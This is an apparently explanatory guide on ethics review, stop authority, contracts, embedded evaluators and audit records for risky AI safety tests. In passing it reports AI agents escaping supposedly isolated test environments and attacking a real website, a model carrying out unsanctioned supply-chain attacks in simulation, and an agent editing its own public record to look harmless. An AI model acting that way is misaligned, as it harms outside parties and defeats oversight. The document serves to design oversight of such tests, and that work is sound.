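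A more realistic test isn't always more informative. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system and then to many agents introduces more sources of variation. Simulations can also reveal a lot. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models.

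In the worked example, the realism of the live test would have to add more value than the expected harm from live access. Suppose the live test has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and the simulation 75 per cent, with everything else unchanged. The simulation is then worth 0.23 units, so live access adds 0.125. If live access also brings a 2 per cent chance of an incident costing 10 units, the expected harm is 0.2 and the simulation is the better choice. If the incident would cost only 5 units, the live test is slightly better, though the people who might be attacked still haven't agreed to it. If the simulation had a sensitivity of 60 per cent, its result wouldn't change the decision. The live test might then be necessary, but the reviewer would still have to ask whether it was proportionate.

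Nobody knows these quantities well, so it is often sensible to run the simulation first. Gupta and colleagues advise teams to judge each further evaluation by what it would add to what they already know. If the simulation indicates danger, the live test may add nothing. Even if the live test then indicated no danger, the chance of danger would still be about 8 per cent, assuming the two tests err independently, and the developer would still hold the system back. If the simulation indicates no danger, a live test could still catch something it missed.

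The team also has options between the two. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes guidance the three US agencies published on 16 October 2026 ("SI" stands for super intelligence). The agencies recommend limiting agents to a list of approved network destinations and routing their traffic through a monitored gateway. Such a list protects strangers only if none of the approved sites lets the agent post messages or code.

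None of this helps if the simulation isn't closed. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes another test involving Irregular, this time with an OpenAI model, in which a supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet. The model attacked a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. A simulation therefore needs the same proof of isolation as any other closed test.

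### Whether a good purpose makes review unnecessary

Someone might object that safety research needs no ethics review because its purpose is to prevent harm. This is right only if the research really has that purpose, research with that purpose does more good than harm, and research that does more good than harm needs no review.

Most safety researchers probably want to prevent harm, but they decide for themselves whether to call an experiment safety research, and one experiment can have several purposes. For example, a company may test a model's hacking ability both to design safeguards and to show customers how capable the model is. A particular test can also be only distantly related to a good overall purpose, as in the British comparison of two cyber ranges.

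The claim that such research does more good than harm is much weaker, because good intentions don't guarantee good effects. A well-meant test can involve deceiving a volunteer or injure a tester, and in the worked example the weaker test has no value for the release decision, whatever its designers hoped. Gupta and colleagues warn that developers can easily fall into wishful thinking and play down immediate harms for the sake of vaguer long-term benefits. Their example is adversarial testing, where people have to look at disturbing output now so that a product may be safer later. The benefit may well be real, but it is much harder to check than the harm, and the people who predict it want to run the test.

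Even if a test would do more good than harm, a reviewer might find a version that yields as much information and hurts fewer people, and the people at risk may be entitled to have someone outside the project consider their interests. Ethics boards review medical research even though it also aims to prevent suffering. When doctors want to give some patients a placebo, for instance, it matters whether those patients would miss out on a proven treatment.

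Safety research needs review even when its purpose is good. A good purpose counts in favour of a test, and it means that refusing or delaying a good test can also harm people.

### The burden of review

Review can delay urgent work, discourage independent researchers and turn into mere paperwork. These objections are much stronger than the argument that researchers have good intentions, because they apply even when the reviewers are competent and the researchers need oversight.

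Delaying a test of an unreleased system makes the developer and its customers wait. Once the system has been released, a delay also leaves anyone it endangers exposed for longer, so review should be fastest for tests of released systems. Skipping review can cause delays too. After the incident in its cyber test, AISI took roughly two months to strengthen its security before it could resume most of its evaluations. A week of review beforehand would have been worthwhile if it had prevented the incident, though it might not have.

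American environmental law shows how review can go wrong. Since 1970, the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to examine and document environmental effects before they make certain decisions, but not to choose the least damaging option. Gupta and colleagues summarise the criticisms: agencies predict effects badly and rarely monitor what happens afterwards, exemptions for harmless projects have become a loophole, and slow reviews delay clean-energy projects that would help the environment. An AI laboratory could easily repeat these failures, documenting every test at length without checking whether its predictions came true.

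Independent researchers face a different deterrent, mainly from the companies whose models they test. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and that companies had suspended some researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. The paper also reports that researchers delay work or choose safer and less important problems, but this is based on informal discussions with colleagues and doesn't measure how much research has been lost. Fear of suspension is still reasonable, because losing an account can end a project.

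Longpre and colleagues propose that companies give researchers two kinds of protection. A company offering a legal safe harbour promises not to take legal action against people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws, and one offering a technical safe harbour promises not to suspend their accounts for such work. To keep criminals from using these protections, companies could let universities or non-profit organisations decide who qualifies, or offer a transparent appeal. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of seven major developers offered comprehensive protection, though some may have changed their policies since.

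An ethical impact assessment could help these researchers. The US Department of Justice has advised prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, which it defines partly as work "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public". An assessment dated before the test would be decent evidence that the test was designed this way. The developer of the tested model shouldn't control the review, because it could then block research that might embarrass it. A university or non-profit organisation that vets researchers' accounts might also supply a reviewer for researchers without an institution.

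Legal protection for researchers shouldn't replace review. A developer can promise not to sue a researcher, but it can't waive the rights of a stranger whose computer the researcher's AI agent attacks.

### Three levels of review

Review is a burden, so it is sensible to do less of it where less can go wrong. Dekker and colleagues propose this for experiments with AI in schools, where treating every application alike would either create red tape or underestimate the serious risks. They grade applications on a six-level scale of automation. They advise gradual testing at the lower levels and require it from the fourth, where teachers begin handing oversight to the software.

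Automation alone is a poor guide to the risk of a laboratory test, because an uplift study can be dangerous even when the model only answers questions. The risk also depends on what access the testers have. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the security risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access. They rate permission to alter a model's internals as high risk in four of eight categories, including removal of safety features and continued access after a test should have ended. They rate ordinary questioning as high risk only for attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The ratings, which they call indicative, draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Because the ratings concern the security of models more than harm to people, an assessor can use the same method but would need to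 score the risks again.

For AI safety experiments, three levels would probably be enough:

| Level | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | No participants, private data, distressing or hazardous material, or agents with tools | A model with its usual safeguards answers multiple-choice questions |
| One reviewer | Possible harm is limited and reversible, and no outsider is exposed if the test goes to plan | Red-teamers work with upsetting text, or a well-understood older model attacks isolated practice machines |
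| Full panel | The test exposes outsiders even if it goes to plan, or a leak, an escape or a participant's new skills could cause severe harm | A pathogen uplift study, a cyber agent with live internet access, or a new and highly capable model with its safeguards off |

A test that meets any condition for a higher level of review should get that level of review. The new model in the last row needs a full panel even on a closed network, because OpenAI had tested its environment and the agents still got out. Each level should also have a deadline, perhaps two working days for one reviewer and ten for a panel. If the deadline passes without a decision, the team should be able to complain to someone senior, but shouldn't treat the test as approved.

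Approval should lapse when the facts behind it change. A team should have to ask again in any of these cases:

- A more capable model joins the test, or the tested model does something that the approval assumed it couldn't do.
- The agent gets a new tool or network connection, or the team gets permission to alter the model.
- A barrier fails, or an agent leaves its permitted scope.
- Somebody finds a fault in an environment or piece of software that the test shares with others.
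- Six months have passed.

New capabilities are the hardest of these to define, since nearly every model is better than the last at something. A workable rule is that approval lapses if the new model solves any task in the test that no approved model has solved. The team can check this on isolated machines before giving the model wider access. The condition about shared faults comes from Irregular's experience. According to SC Media, the company traced the incidents its customers disclosed to the same problem in one test scenario, so when one customer discovered an incident, the others had reason to stop and check their own tests.

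Published work supports the parts of this scheme to different degrees:

| Part of the scheme | Support |
|---|---|
| Live internet access needs a specific justification | Current policy at AISI |
| Senior leaders must be satisfied with the risk before a test starts or resumes | Voluntary official US guidance, as reported by The Vanguard USA |
| Low-risk experiments get quick review and high-risk ones get thorough review | Proposal for education research by Dekker and colleagues |
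| Risk depends on the kind of access | Security proposal by Hurel and colleagues |
| An outside board reviews tests that affect people who haven't consented | Proposal by Gupta and colleagues |
| The three levels, their conditions, the deadlines and the rules on when approval lapses | Inference from these sources and the incidents of 2026 |

The official American guidance relies on senior leaders, who may want the result as much as the team does, so it is a weaker check than outside review. It is still better than letting the team decide alone.

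Any system with levels of review gives teams a reason to aim for the lowest one. A team might divide a risky project into several small tests, each of which qualifies for self-assessment, or describe an agent's tools so vaguely that they sound harmless. The reviewer should therefore judge related tests as one project and examine a random sample of the self-assessments, including some from teams that have never had a problem. The sample should include finished tests so the reviewer can compare the harm a team predicted with what happened.

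## Who proposes, reviews and stops a test

Requiring a panel to approve a dangerous test does little good if the panel can't refuse it, or if nobody can halt the test once it has started. Seven roles cover the work from the proposal to the last run:

| Role | Duties | Powers | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal investigator | Writes the assessment, runs the test as approved, reports surprises | Can change the design before approval and stop the test, but can't approve it | Wants the result, and perhaps a publication or promotion |
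| Reviewer | Questions the assessment and its evidence, considers people who can't object | Can approve, change or refuse the test, and decides on any restart | May share an employer or a field's habits with the team |
| Security lead | Checks the barriers, arranges live monitoring | Can keep the model disconnected until the checks are complete | May have built the barriers |
| Holder of the stop authority | Stays reachable whenever runs are under way | Can halt everything at once | May report to someone who needs the result |
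| Model developer | Supplies the model, shares what it knows of the model's past misbehaviour | Can cut off access to the model | Wants a flattering result, and can punish a critic by withdrawing access |
| Outside evaluator | Designs and runs its own tests, reports what it couldn't check | Can decline or stop a test, and publish what the contract allows | Depends on the developer for access, and sometimes for money |
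| Senior officer | Reads the assessment and signs for the risk that remains | Can refuse a test that the reviewer approved, but can't approve one that the reviewer refused | Also answers for deadlines and revenue |

No standard prescribes this division of roles. CEN's procedure is a precedent for the separate reviewer, and the American guidance of October 2026 is a precedent for the senior officer. Most of the limits on their powers are inferences from that year's incidents.

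A university group of three can't fill seven posts separately, but it can safely combine some of them. The security lead can also hold the stop authority, because both jobs call for caution. A head of department can act as the senior officer, and a colleague from another university can review. Only the roles of investigator and reviewer must not be combined.

The senior officer accepts only the remaining risk to the organisation, such as a lost week or a fine. Her signature doesn't replace the consent of anyone else at risk, such as a volunteer maintainer of public software whom an agent might deceive. She also shouldn't be in charge of launching the product. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's attorney general alleged a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement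 with four firms*. A similar allegation would be easier to believe if the officer's bonus depended on a release date.

### Why the investigator writes the assessment but doesn't approve it

The investigator is well placed to write the assessment because she knows the most about the test and can still change it easily. If she realises while listing the affected parties that an agent could email strangers, she can remove the email account that afternoon. An ethics specialist might write a better assessment, but the investigator could then treat it as someone else's responsibility.

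The investigator who proposes a test shouldn't approve its ethical assessment, because she wants the test to happen. Even an honest investigator who has spent four months building a practice network will find it easy to believe that its barriers hold. Rumman Chowdhury, the head of Humane Intelligence, criticised a related practice in a keynote described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. She was concerned that results are biased when companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". An investigator who assesses the possible harm from her own test has the same problem, and if she underestimates that harm, the people who suffer are often strangers to her.

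Separating the jobs of proposing and reviewing a test doesn't help much if the reviewer sees only what the investigator chose to write. The reviewer should therefore be able to question the security lead without the investigator present and ask for the evidence behind any claim. The investigator may also write carelessly because someone else will check her work, so she should remain accountable for the test after approval, including for facts she left out.

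### Dangerous biological research in the United States

American oversight of dangerous biology provides a detailed precedent. In May 2024 the White House science office issued a policy on federally funded research with certain pathogens and toxins. It covered work whose results someone could misuse to do serious harm, and work that might make a pathogen more able to cause a pandemic. Four parties had separate tasks:

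1. The principal investigator made the first assessment. While preparing the proposal, she judged whether the project was within the policy's scope, and she had to keep reassessing it as the research went on.
2. The institutional review entity, a committee set up by the university or institute, checked her judgement. If the project was in scope, the committee worked with her to weigh the risks and benefits and draft a plan for reducing the risks. Members involved in the project had to stand aside.
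3. The institutional contact for dual use research (research that people can use for good or harm) answered questions about the rules and dealt with the funder on the institution's behalf.
4. The funding agency examined the assessment and the plan. Research in scope couldn't start until the agency had approved the plan, and projects in the more dangerous category needed a further review at the level of the government department.

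AI laboratories could copy most of this directly. The institutional contact is easy to overlook, but someone who finds a laboratory's agent on their server needs to know whom to call, as does an evaluator who notices something odd at night.

The first step is the weak point, because the committee may never see a project that its investigator wrongly considers harmless. CEN handles this better by having an independent body review findings that a project raises no ethical issues. For AI tests, checking a random sample of self-assessments would serve the same purpose with less work.

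The 2024 policy is best treated as historical. On 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly research that makes a pathogen more harmful or transmissible. The order gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, with stronger independent oversight, audits and enforcement. In June 2025 the National Institutes of Health, the largest federal funder of biomedical research, told institutions to search their own projects and report any that met the order's definition. The September 2025 deadline passed without a new policy. A replacement may have appeared since, so anyone citing the American rules as current should check first.

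The order was meant to make oversight depend less on the researchers, but the first step in carrying it out still relied on institutions to report themselves. This is hard to avoid because outsiders rarely know what a laboratory is planning. Self-assessment is a reasonable way to start a review as long as someone else can inspect unreported projects.

The funder's role in biology is the hardest part to copy for AI, because a federal agency can withhold money from a university, but a large AI developer pays for its own tests. Biology has the same gap for research without federal funding, and the 2025 order called for a separate strategy to address it. When a company pays for its own tests, an outside auditor could at least check that the reviews took place. Grant-makers and government departments that pay for AI tests could release the money only after approval, as funders do in biology.

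### Decisions while a test is running

AISI's incident in July 2026 showed how a decision made during planning can be wrong by the time the test runs. In its October account, AISI describes changes to its decisions about risk and to its technical security. Several of its teams worked on these changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security authority. By the time of the account, AISI had completed what it calls the first phase of this work.

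The new duty to justify internet access makes staff consider the risk before a test, and live monitoring lets them reconsider it while they can still intervene. In August, the NCSC's chief technology officer called for real-time oversight and clear plans for responding to the unexpected, and warned that detection after an incident wouldn't be enough.

Monitoring helps only if the person watching can act. If she has to find the investigator, explain the alert and persuade him to stop the test, the agent may have an extra hour on somebody's server. Whenever a run is under way, she should have the authority to stop it herself or a direct line to the person who has it.

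Other laboratories don't have to follow AISI's example. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI offers its expertise to an industry-wide effort without seeking to impose requirements on developers. It hopes the resulting practices could later inform formal standards.

### What Anthropic asks of outside evaluators

Developers can already set conditions for evaluators when they provide a model. After the incidents of 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The full set applies when an organisation runs cyber tests with its own agents, software or environment. Anthropic has resumed outside cyber testing on these terms and says it follows them internally.

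By default, the test environment has no internet access and can connect only to the developer's interface to the model. The keys to that interface stay outside the environment. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first consider whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope.

Before the main test, the evaluator has the model look for flaws in its own enclosure. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People closely supervise this check, which runs without internet access and preferably inside a second enclosure. The check is sensible because AI agents can be good at exploring their surroundings. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a closed environment had worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed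 part of its research timeline. But an escape attempt is also a dangerous test, so the reviewer should approve it separately.

The evaluator must also write the scope into every prompt as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet". A statement such as "You do not have internet access" can be false, and the model may then doubt whether anything it sees is real. A monitor given the scope must check the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout the run. If the run goes outside the scope, the monitor ends it and alerts a person.

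These conditions cover containment well but leave some responsibilities unassigned. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the person who gets the alert should work for the developer or the evaluator, or who must contact the owner of an outside system that the model has entered. The conditions also give a developer some power over its evaluators, because it could use strict conditions to exclude one it found too critical. The developer should therefore apply the same conditions to every evaluator and give written reasons when it turns one away.

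### How responsibility falls between two organisations

In a joint test, each organisation sees only part of what is happening. The developer knows how the model behaved in earlier tests and can often see what the model writes. The evaluator knows how the machines are connected and can see the traffic between them. Either can reasonably assume the other has checked something, as in the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

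The evaluator and the developer can both stop the test. The evaluator can disconnect the machines, and the developer can cut off the model if it runs on the developer's computers. Neither needs to wait for the other if the contract gives both the right to stop. Cutting off the model doesn't remove what an agent has already left behind, such as a malicious package on a public site, so somebody must also be responsible for cleaning up.

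The contract should settle these matters before the first run:

- Isolation: who checks it, how, and who receives the evidence?
- Monitoring: whose employee watches the test, and during which hours?
- Stopping: can either side halt the test without paying a penalty or losing its fee?
- Restarting: which reviewer must agree, and may one side resume without the other?
- Outsiders: who warns the people affected, how quickly, and who warns other customers using the same environment?
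- Damage: who pays an outsider for repairs?
- Publication: what may the evaluator publish, including about questions it couldn't examine?

The contract terms on stopping a test and on liability for damage need the most care. An evaluator paid only for finished tests has a financial reason to ignore a doubtful alert. Paying for stopped tests too would reduce that incentive. If each organisation is liable only for its own mistakes, an outsider who is harmed could wait a year for compensation while they argue over who was at fault. It would be fairer for one of them to pay the outsider first and recover the money from the other later. Neither proposal is established practice in AI testing.

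### Internal challenge teams and outside review

A developer can appoint some of its own staff to argue against a plan. This challenge team knows the company's systems, can start at once and can see confidential material, but its members depend on the company for their salaries. An outside reviewer is more independent of the company but usually has less access to information.

Anthropic used both internal and outside reviewers for *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Anthropic's deployed models, mainly Claude Opus 4, would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. They judged this risk very low but not negligible. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and the outside evaluator METR took part in several rounds of revision, saw evidence beyond what was in the report and wrote separate reviews.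 Both agreed with the level of risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues substantially revised their account of how sabotage might happen, and the work also supported changes to how Anthropic trains its models.

The agreement between the two reviews is less impressive than it might seem, because both teams had helped revise the report and relied on access from Anthropic. The criticisms are better evidence that the reviewers were free to disagree. Anthropic published both reviews, so readers can see objections that a single agreed text would have hidden. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't accept every concern and that more time might have resolved some of the disagreements.

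This procedure would come too late for a dangerous experiment and give the reviewers too little power. The report came out in late October 2025 and described risks as they had stood that summer, from models already in use. Publishing without waiting for consensus was reasonable for a pilot report, but a team shouldn't begin a dangerous test while the reviewer has an unresolved objection.

A sensible arrangement would have an internal challenge team review every test that needs more than self-assessment, and add an outside reviewer for the most dangerous ones. The internal team can find technical mistakes early. The outside reviewer is there mainly so that someone can refuse a test that everyone in the company wants to run.

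### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside the company they evaluate. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which would allow evaluators to observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. They could then check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic adds that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

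An embedded evaluator with this kind of access might notice a dangerous test for which nobody wrote an assessment, or find that a team had added a network connection after approval. A reviewer who sees only the submitted assessments can't catch these problems. But after a year alongside the research team, an evaluator may start to share its view of what counts as normal. Changing the evaluators regularly would help, though it would mean losing people who know the systems.

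OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised access like an employee's in September 2026. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI states that they will get some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. The terms vary a good deal, as the newsletter writer thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

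- Apollo has a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
- METR sets its own priorities, but within a single large training run and the access that OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than METR's own proposal for such assessments.
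- Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and can't publish results about models used only inside the company.
- Goodfire studies the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of an evaluator's team and choose which staff they interview. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its argument doesn't depend on anyone's trust in the magazine.

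OpenAI replies that it has to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that this is a first phase. Confidentiality is a good reason to remove a trade secret from a report, but a much weaker reason to let the company choose who is interviewed, because it could pick people who saw nothing wrong. A better rule would let the evaluator choose whom to interview, require the company to put any objection in writing, and allow the evaluator to publish the number of refusals.

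Employees also need to feel safe answering an evaluator's questions. According to thezvi, OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, other employees may now hesitate to tell an evaluator anything awkward. The agreement should state what employees may disclose and protect them when they disclose it.

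### Evaluators with other business ties

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, and Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its part. The same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on what makes such evaluators independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter's minimum conditions are that frontier AI companies shouldn't own or govern the evaluator, that it shouldn't have other significant business with them, and that no payment or reward should depend on what it finds.

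Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, under a partnership announced in December 2025. Direct payment alone doesn't break the letter's rules, which exclude only payment that depends on the findings. But a firm that hopes to keep a valuable partner has a reason to be lenient even if its fee is fixed.

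Anthropic defends its direct funding on the grounds that the work is important and urgent, and thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It values Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI. It expects developers to work with several evaluators at once, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that it describes the arrangement as non-exclusive. In September, Anthropic was discussing a role in the work for METR, which would use its own funding.

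Urgency is a fair reason to pay an evaluator before a public fund exists. It doesn't explain why the evaluator had to be an existing business partner, though few firms may be able to supply enough people. Using several evaluators is the best reply, since an evaluator without commercial ties could contradict Accenture. This works only if that evaluator sees the same evidence and can publish its disagreement.

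Critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned the independence of METR, a non-profit evaluator, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which answers concerns about money but not about friendships, former colleagues or shared beliefs. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field, so an evaluator should disclose them and keep anyone with a close tie out of the decision. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of organisations, which is a good reason to train more evaluators.

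Independence also depends on who controls the text. METR assessed, without payment, whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, while METR approved the final version. Such editing is acceptable if the company only corrects facts and removes secrets, but readers can't tell what else it changed. Publishing a short list of the kinds of edits made would largely solve this.

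For a single experiment, the reviewer shouldn't be someone who would lose income or a job if the test didn't go ahead. This excludes a consultant whose firm is running the test, and probably also a business partner of the developer. Either could still advise the team.

### When the investigator wants to continue and the security lead wants to stop

Suppose a team is testing a new model on a closed network and has finished 300 of 400 planned runs. On Thursday morning the monitor shows that one machine tried to look up an outside web address, which should have been impossible. No data seems to have left the network. The security lead wants to stop the test. The investigator thinks a badly configured tool caused the lookup, and she has promised results by Friday.

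The security lead, who also holds the stop authority, halts all the runs and then tells the investigator. He doesn't need to persuade anyone first. A wrong stop might waste two days, while continuing through a real escape could do 50 times as much harm. As with holding back a system, he should therefore stop if the chance of a real escape is more than about 2 per cent, and an unexplained lookup surely makes it that likely.

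If the investigator replies that the last 100 runs matter, their value is easy to estimate. Suppose the runs are independent and the first 300 showed no dangerous behaviour. The upper bound on its rate is then about 1 per cent, and another 100 clean runs would lower it to 0.75 per cent. Few decisions depend on that difference, and if this one does, the team can do the runs next week.

She may still be right about the tool. If the logs show that the monitoring software made the lookup, the reviewer could allow a restart the next morning. If nobody can find the cause, the test stays stopped. The security lead shouldn't approve the restart alone, because he may be too confident in a barrier he has just repaired. The senior officer can't approve it either, even if a customer is waiting. She or the investigator can appeal once, to a panel the organisation named before the test began, so nobody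 can look for a more agreeable reviewer.

The case is harder if the security lead has only a bad feeling and none of the agreed conditions for stopping has occurred. He should still be able to stop the test, but he should have to explain why in writing within a day, and the reviewer should decide quickly. Some of these stops will be mistakes. If many are, the organisation should look at his judgement or monitoring tools, but it shouldn't punish him for a single stop made in good faith, or the next security lead will wait for proof before stopping a test.

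If the two work for different organisations, the contract should say that if either side stops the test, both must stop. It should also define what stopping involves. In a cyber test, staff should disconnect the network and freeze the machines without wiping them, to preserve the evidence. In a laboratory uplift study, participants may be handling live cultures when the order comes, and will need time to make them safe before leaving the bench.

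## Records that let others check what happened

An investigator can examine a frozen machine to learn what an agent did last, but she also needs to know who approved the test and why staff kept it running after an earlier warning. The audit trail should let someone who had no part in the test answer six questions:

- What did the reviewer approve? Keep every dated version of the assessment, with the reviewer's decision on each.
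- Which model ran, and in what configuration? Keep the exact version of the model, its instructions and tools, the state of its safeguards and the version of the test environment.
- Who changed something, and when? Keep a log of changes, each with a name and a reason.
- What did the model do? Keep the full transcript, the network traffic and all the model's commands, including those the software refused.
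- Whom did the team warn? Keep the alerts and messages, with the times they went out.
- Why did the test continue or stop? Keep a short note by whoever decided, written at the time.

A team will probably keep the transcripts and the model version because it needs them for its own results, but the reasons for its decisions are easier to lose. In June 2026, staff at OpenAI investigated an alert and advised that the run could continue. An outsider would need a note of their reasons, written the same day, to judge that advice fairly.

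Running the test again is a poor substitute for records. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that a May 2026 NIST workshop with more than 400 participants found that AI systems may respond differently under similar conditions, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. Good records also help the laboratory itself. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that an organisation may shut down more than it needs to if it can't tell how far an incident has spread.

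### An audit framework for products

Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, set out a procedure that produces such a file for AI products. A company's own employees audit a product before launch, to check whether it meets the company's stated principles. The paper's example is an imaginary consulting firm with two clients. One wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in its photo booths, and the other wants a tool to screen for child abuse. The audit has five stages:

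1. Scoping. The auditors clarify the purpose of the audit and look for likely harms. The product team supplies its requirements and a statement of the principles it must meet. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which considers how severe the harms could be in that setting.
2. Mapping. The auditors find out who is building what and how the parts fit together. They produce a map of the people involved, diagrams of the system and notes from interviews with engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a standard engineering list of the ways a design could fail and what would follow. If the child-abuse tool raises a false alarm, for example, a family may be separated needlessly.
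3. Artifact collection. The auditors use a checklist to confirm that the product team has written the expected documents. These include a model card, which describes how a model performs for different groups, and a datasheet, which describes the data. The smile detector's datasheet shows that only about 22 per cent of the faces belong to people over 46.
4. Testing. The auditors try to make the system fail, starting with the most serious risks in the FMEA. They record the results and draw up a chart that rates each risk as high, mid or low according to its likelihood and severity.
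5. Reflection. The auditors compare the results with the principles and complete the risk analysis. They write a plan with the engineers for reducing the risks, collect all the documents in a design history file and summarise them in an audit report. The smile detector could then go ahead with more varied training data, while the firm might cancel the child-abuse tool.

The design history file comes from the medical device industry. American law requires manufacturers to document how they design a device, including their reviews, tests and changes. They must also update the hazard analysis when they discover new risks. Raji and colleagues want the AI version to let people reconstruct the key decisions and events in a product's development.

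### What changes for an experiment

Unlike a product, which has one development history, an experiment may have hundreds of runs, and somebody may change the environment between them, so the file needs a record for each run. The scoping documents should cover the harms of running the test as well as of using its result, and the map should include people outside the laboratory who might be affected. At the testing stage, the auditors should test the barriers, the monitors and the stopping procedure, since the team is already testing the model. The final decision is whether to continue, restart or publish.

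Late documents are a bigger problem for an experiment. Raji and colleagues let auditors demand missing documents from the product team afterwards or write the documents themselves. This can work before a launch, because nobody has used the product yet. But if someone describes a network check only after an agent has escaped, that description is weak evidence that anyone did the check. The file should mark such a document as late and give the date it was written.

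An AI agent may be able to alter its own records. In the British test of July 2026, an agent edited its earlier public activity to look harmless. Logs should therefore be kept somewhere the agent can't write to. The American practices of October 2026 also recommend this, and National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that they call for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs.

The purpose of the file should change as well. Raji and colleagues want it to demonstrate that the company followed its values and that the product's benefits outweigh its risks. Someone assembling a file for that purpose has little reason to include evidence against either claim. An experiment's file should also contain failed checks, overruled objections and requests that the reviewer refused. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they audit,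 and that an audit can become a way of managing the organisation's reputation. They see internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks.

### A sample record for one run

The following invented record describes the run that was under way when the security lead in the earlier example halted a test on a closed network:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Approval number | 2026-014, version 3, valid until 2 May 2027 |
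| Run | 301 of 400 |
| Model version | Research model R, saved copy 7 |
| Safeguards | Developer's filters off, live monitor on |
| Instructions and tools | Task 38, instructions version 5; command line and code editor, no email |
| Permitted scope | Practice machines 1 to 12, and no other machine, account or person |
| Environment version | Build 4.2, which another customer also uses |
| Network access | Approved: none. Checked by the security lead at 08:50: no outside address reachable |
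| Start and end | 12 November 2026, 09:12 to 09:44, halted |
| Transcript location | Restricted archive, file R-301; the security team keeps the network log separately |
| Deviations | 09:41: a practice machine tried to look up an outside web address. No data seen leaving. Cause unknown |
| People warned | Investigator 09:46, reviewer 10:05, developer 10:10 |
| Decision and reason | Security lead halted all runs because nobody could explain the lookup |
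| Sign-off | Investigator and security lead, 12 November, 16:30 |
| Later entries | 13 November: logs show that the monitoring software made the lookup. Reviewer allows a restart with build 4.3 |

An October 2026 SC Media commentary recommends most of the technical fields, including the one for whether other customers share the environment. The fields on deviations, warnings and decisions are closer to what Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes for a record of an incident or near miss. No standard format exists, though participants in the NIST workshop asked for one. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI incidents, so a writer should check for newer guidance.

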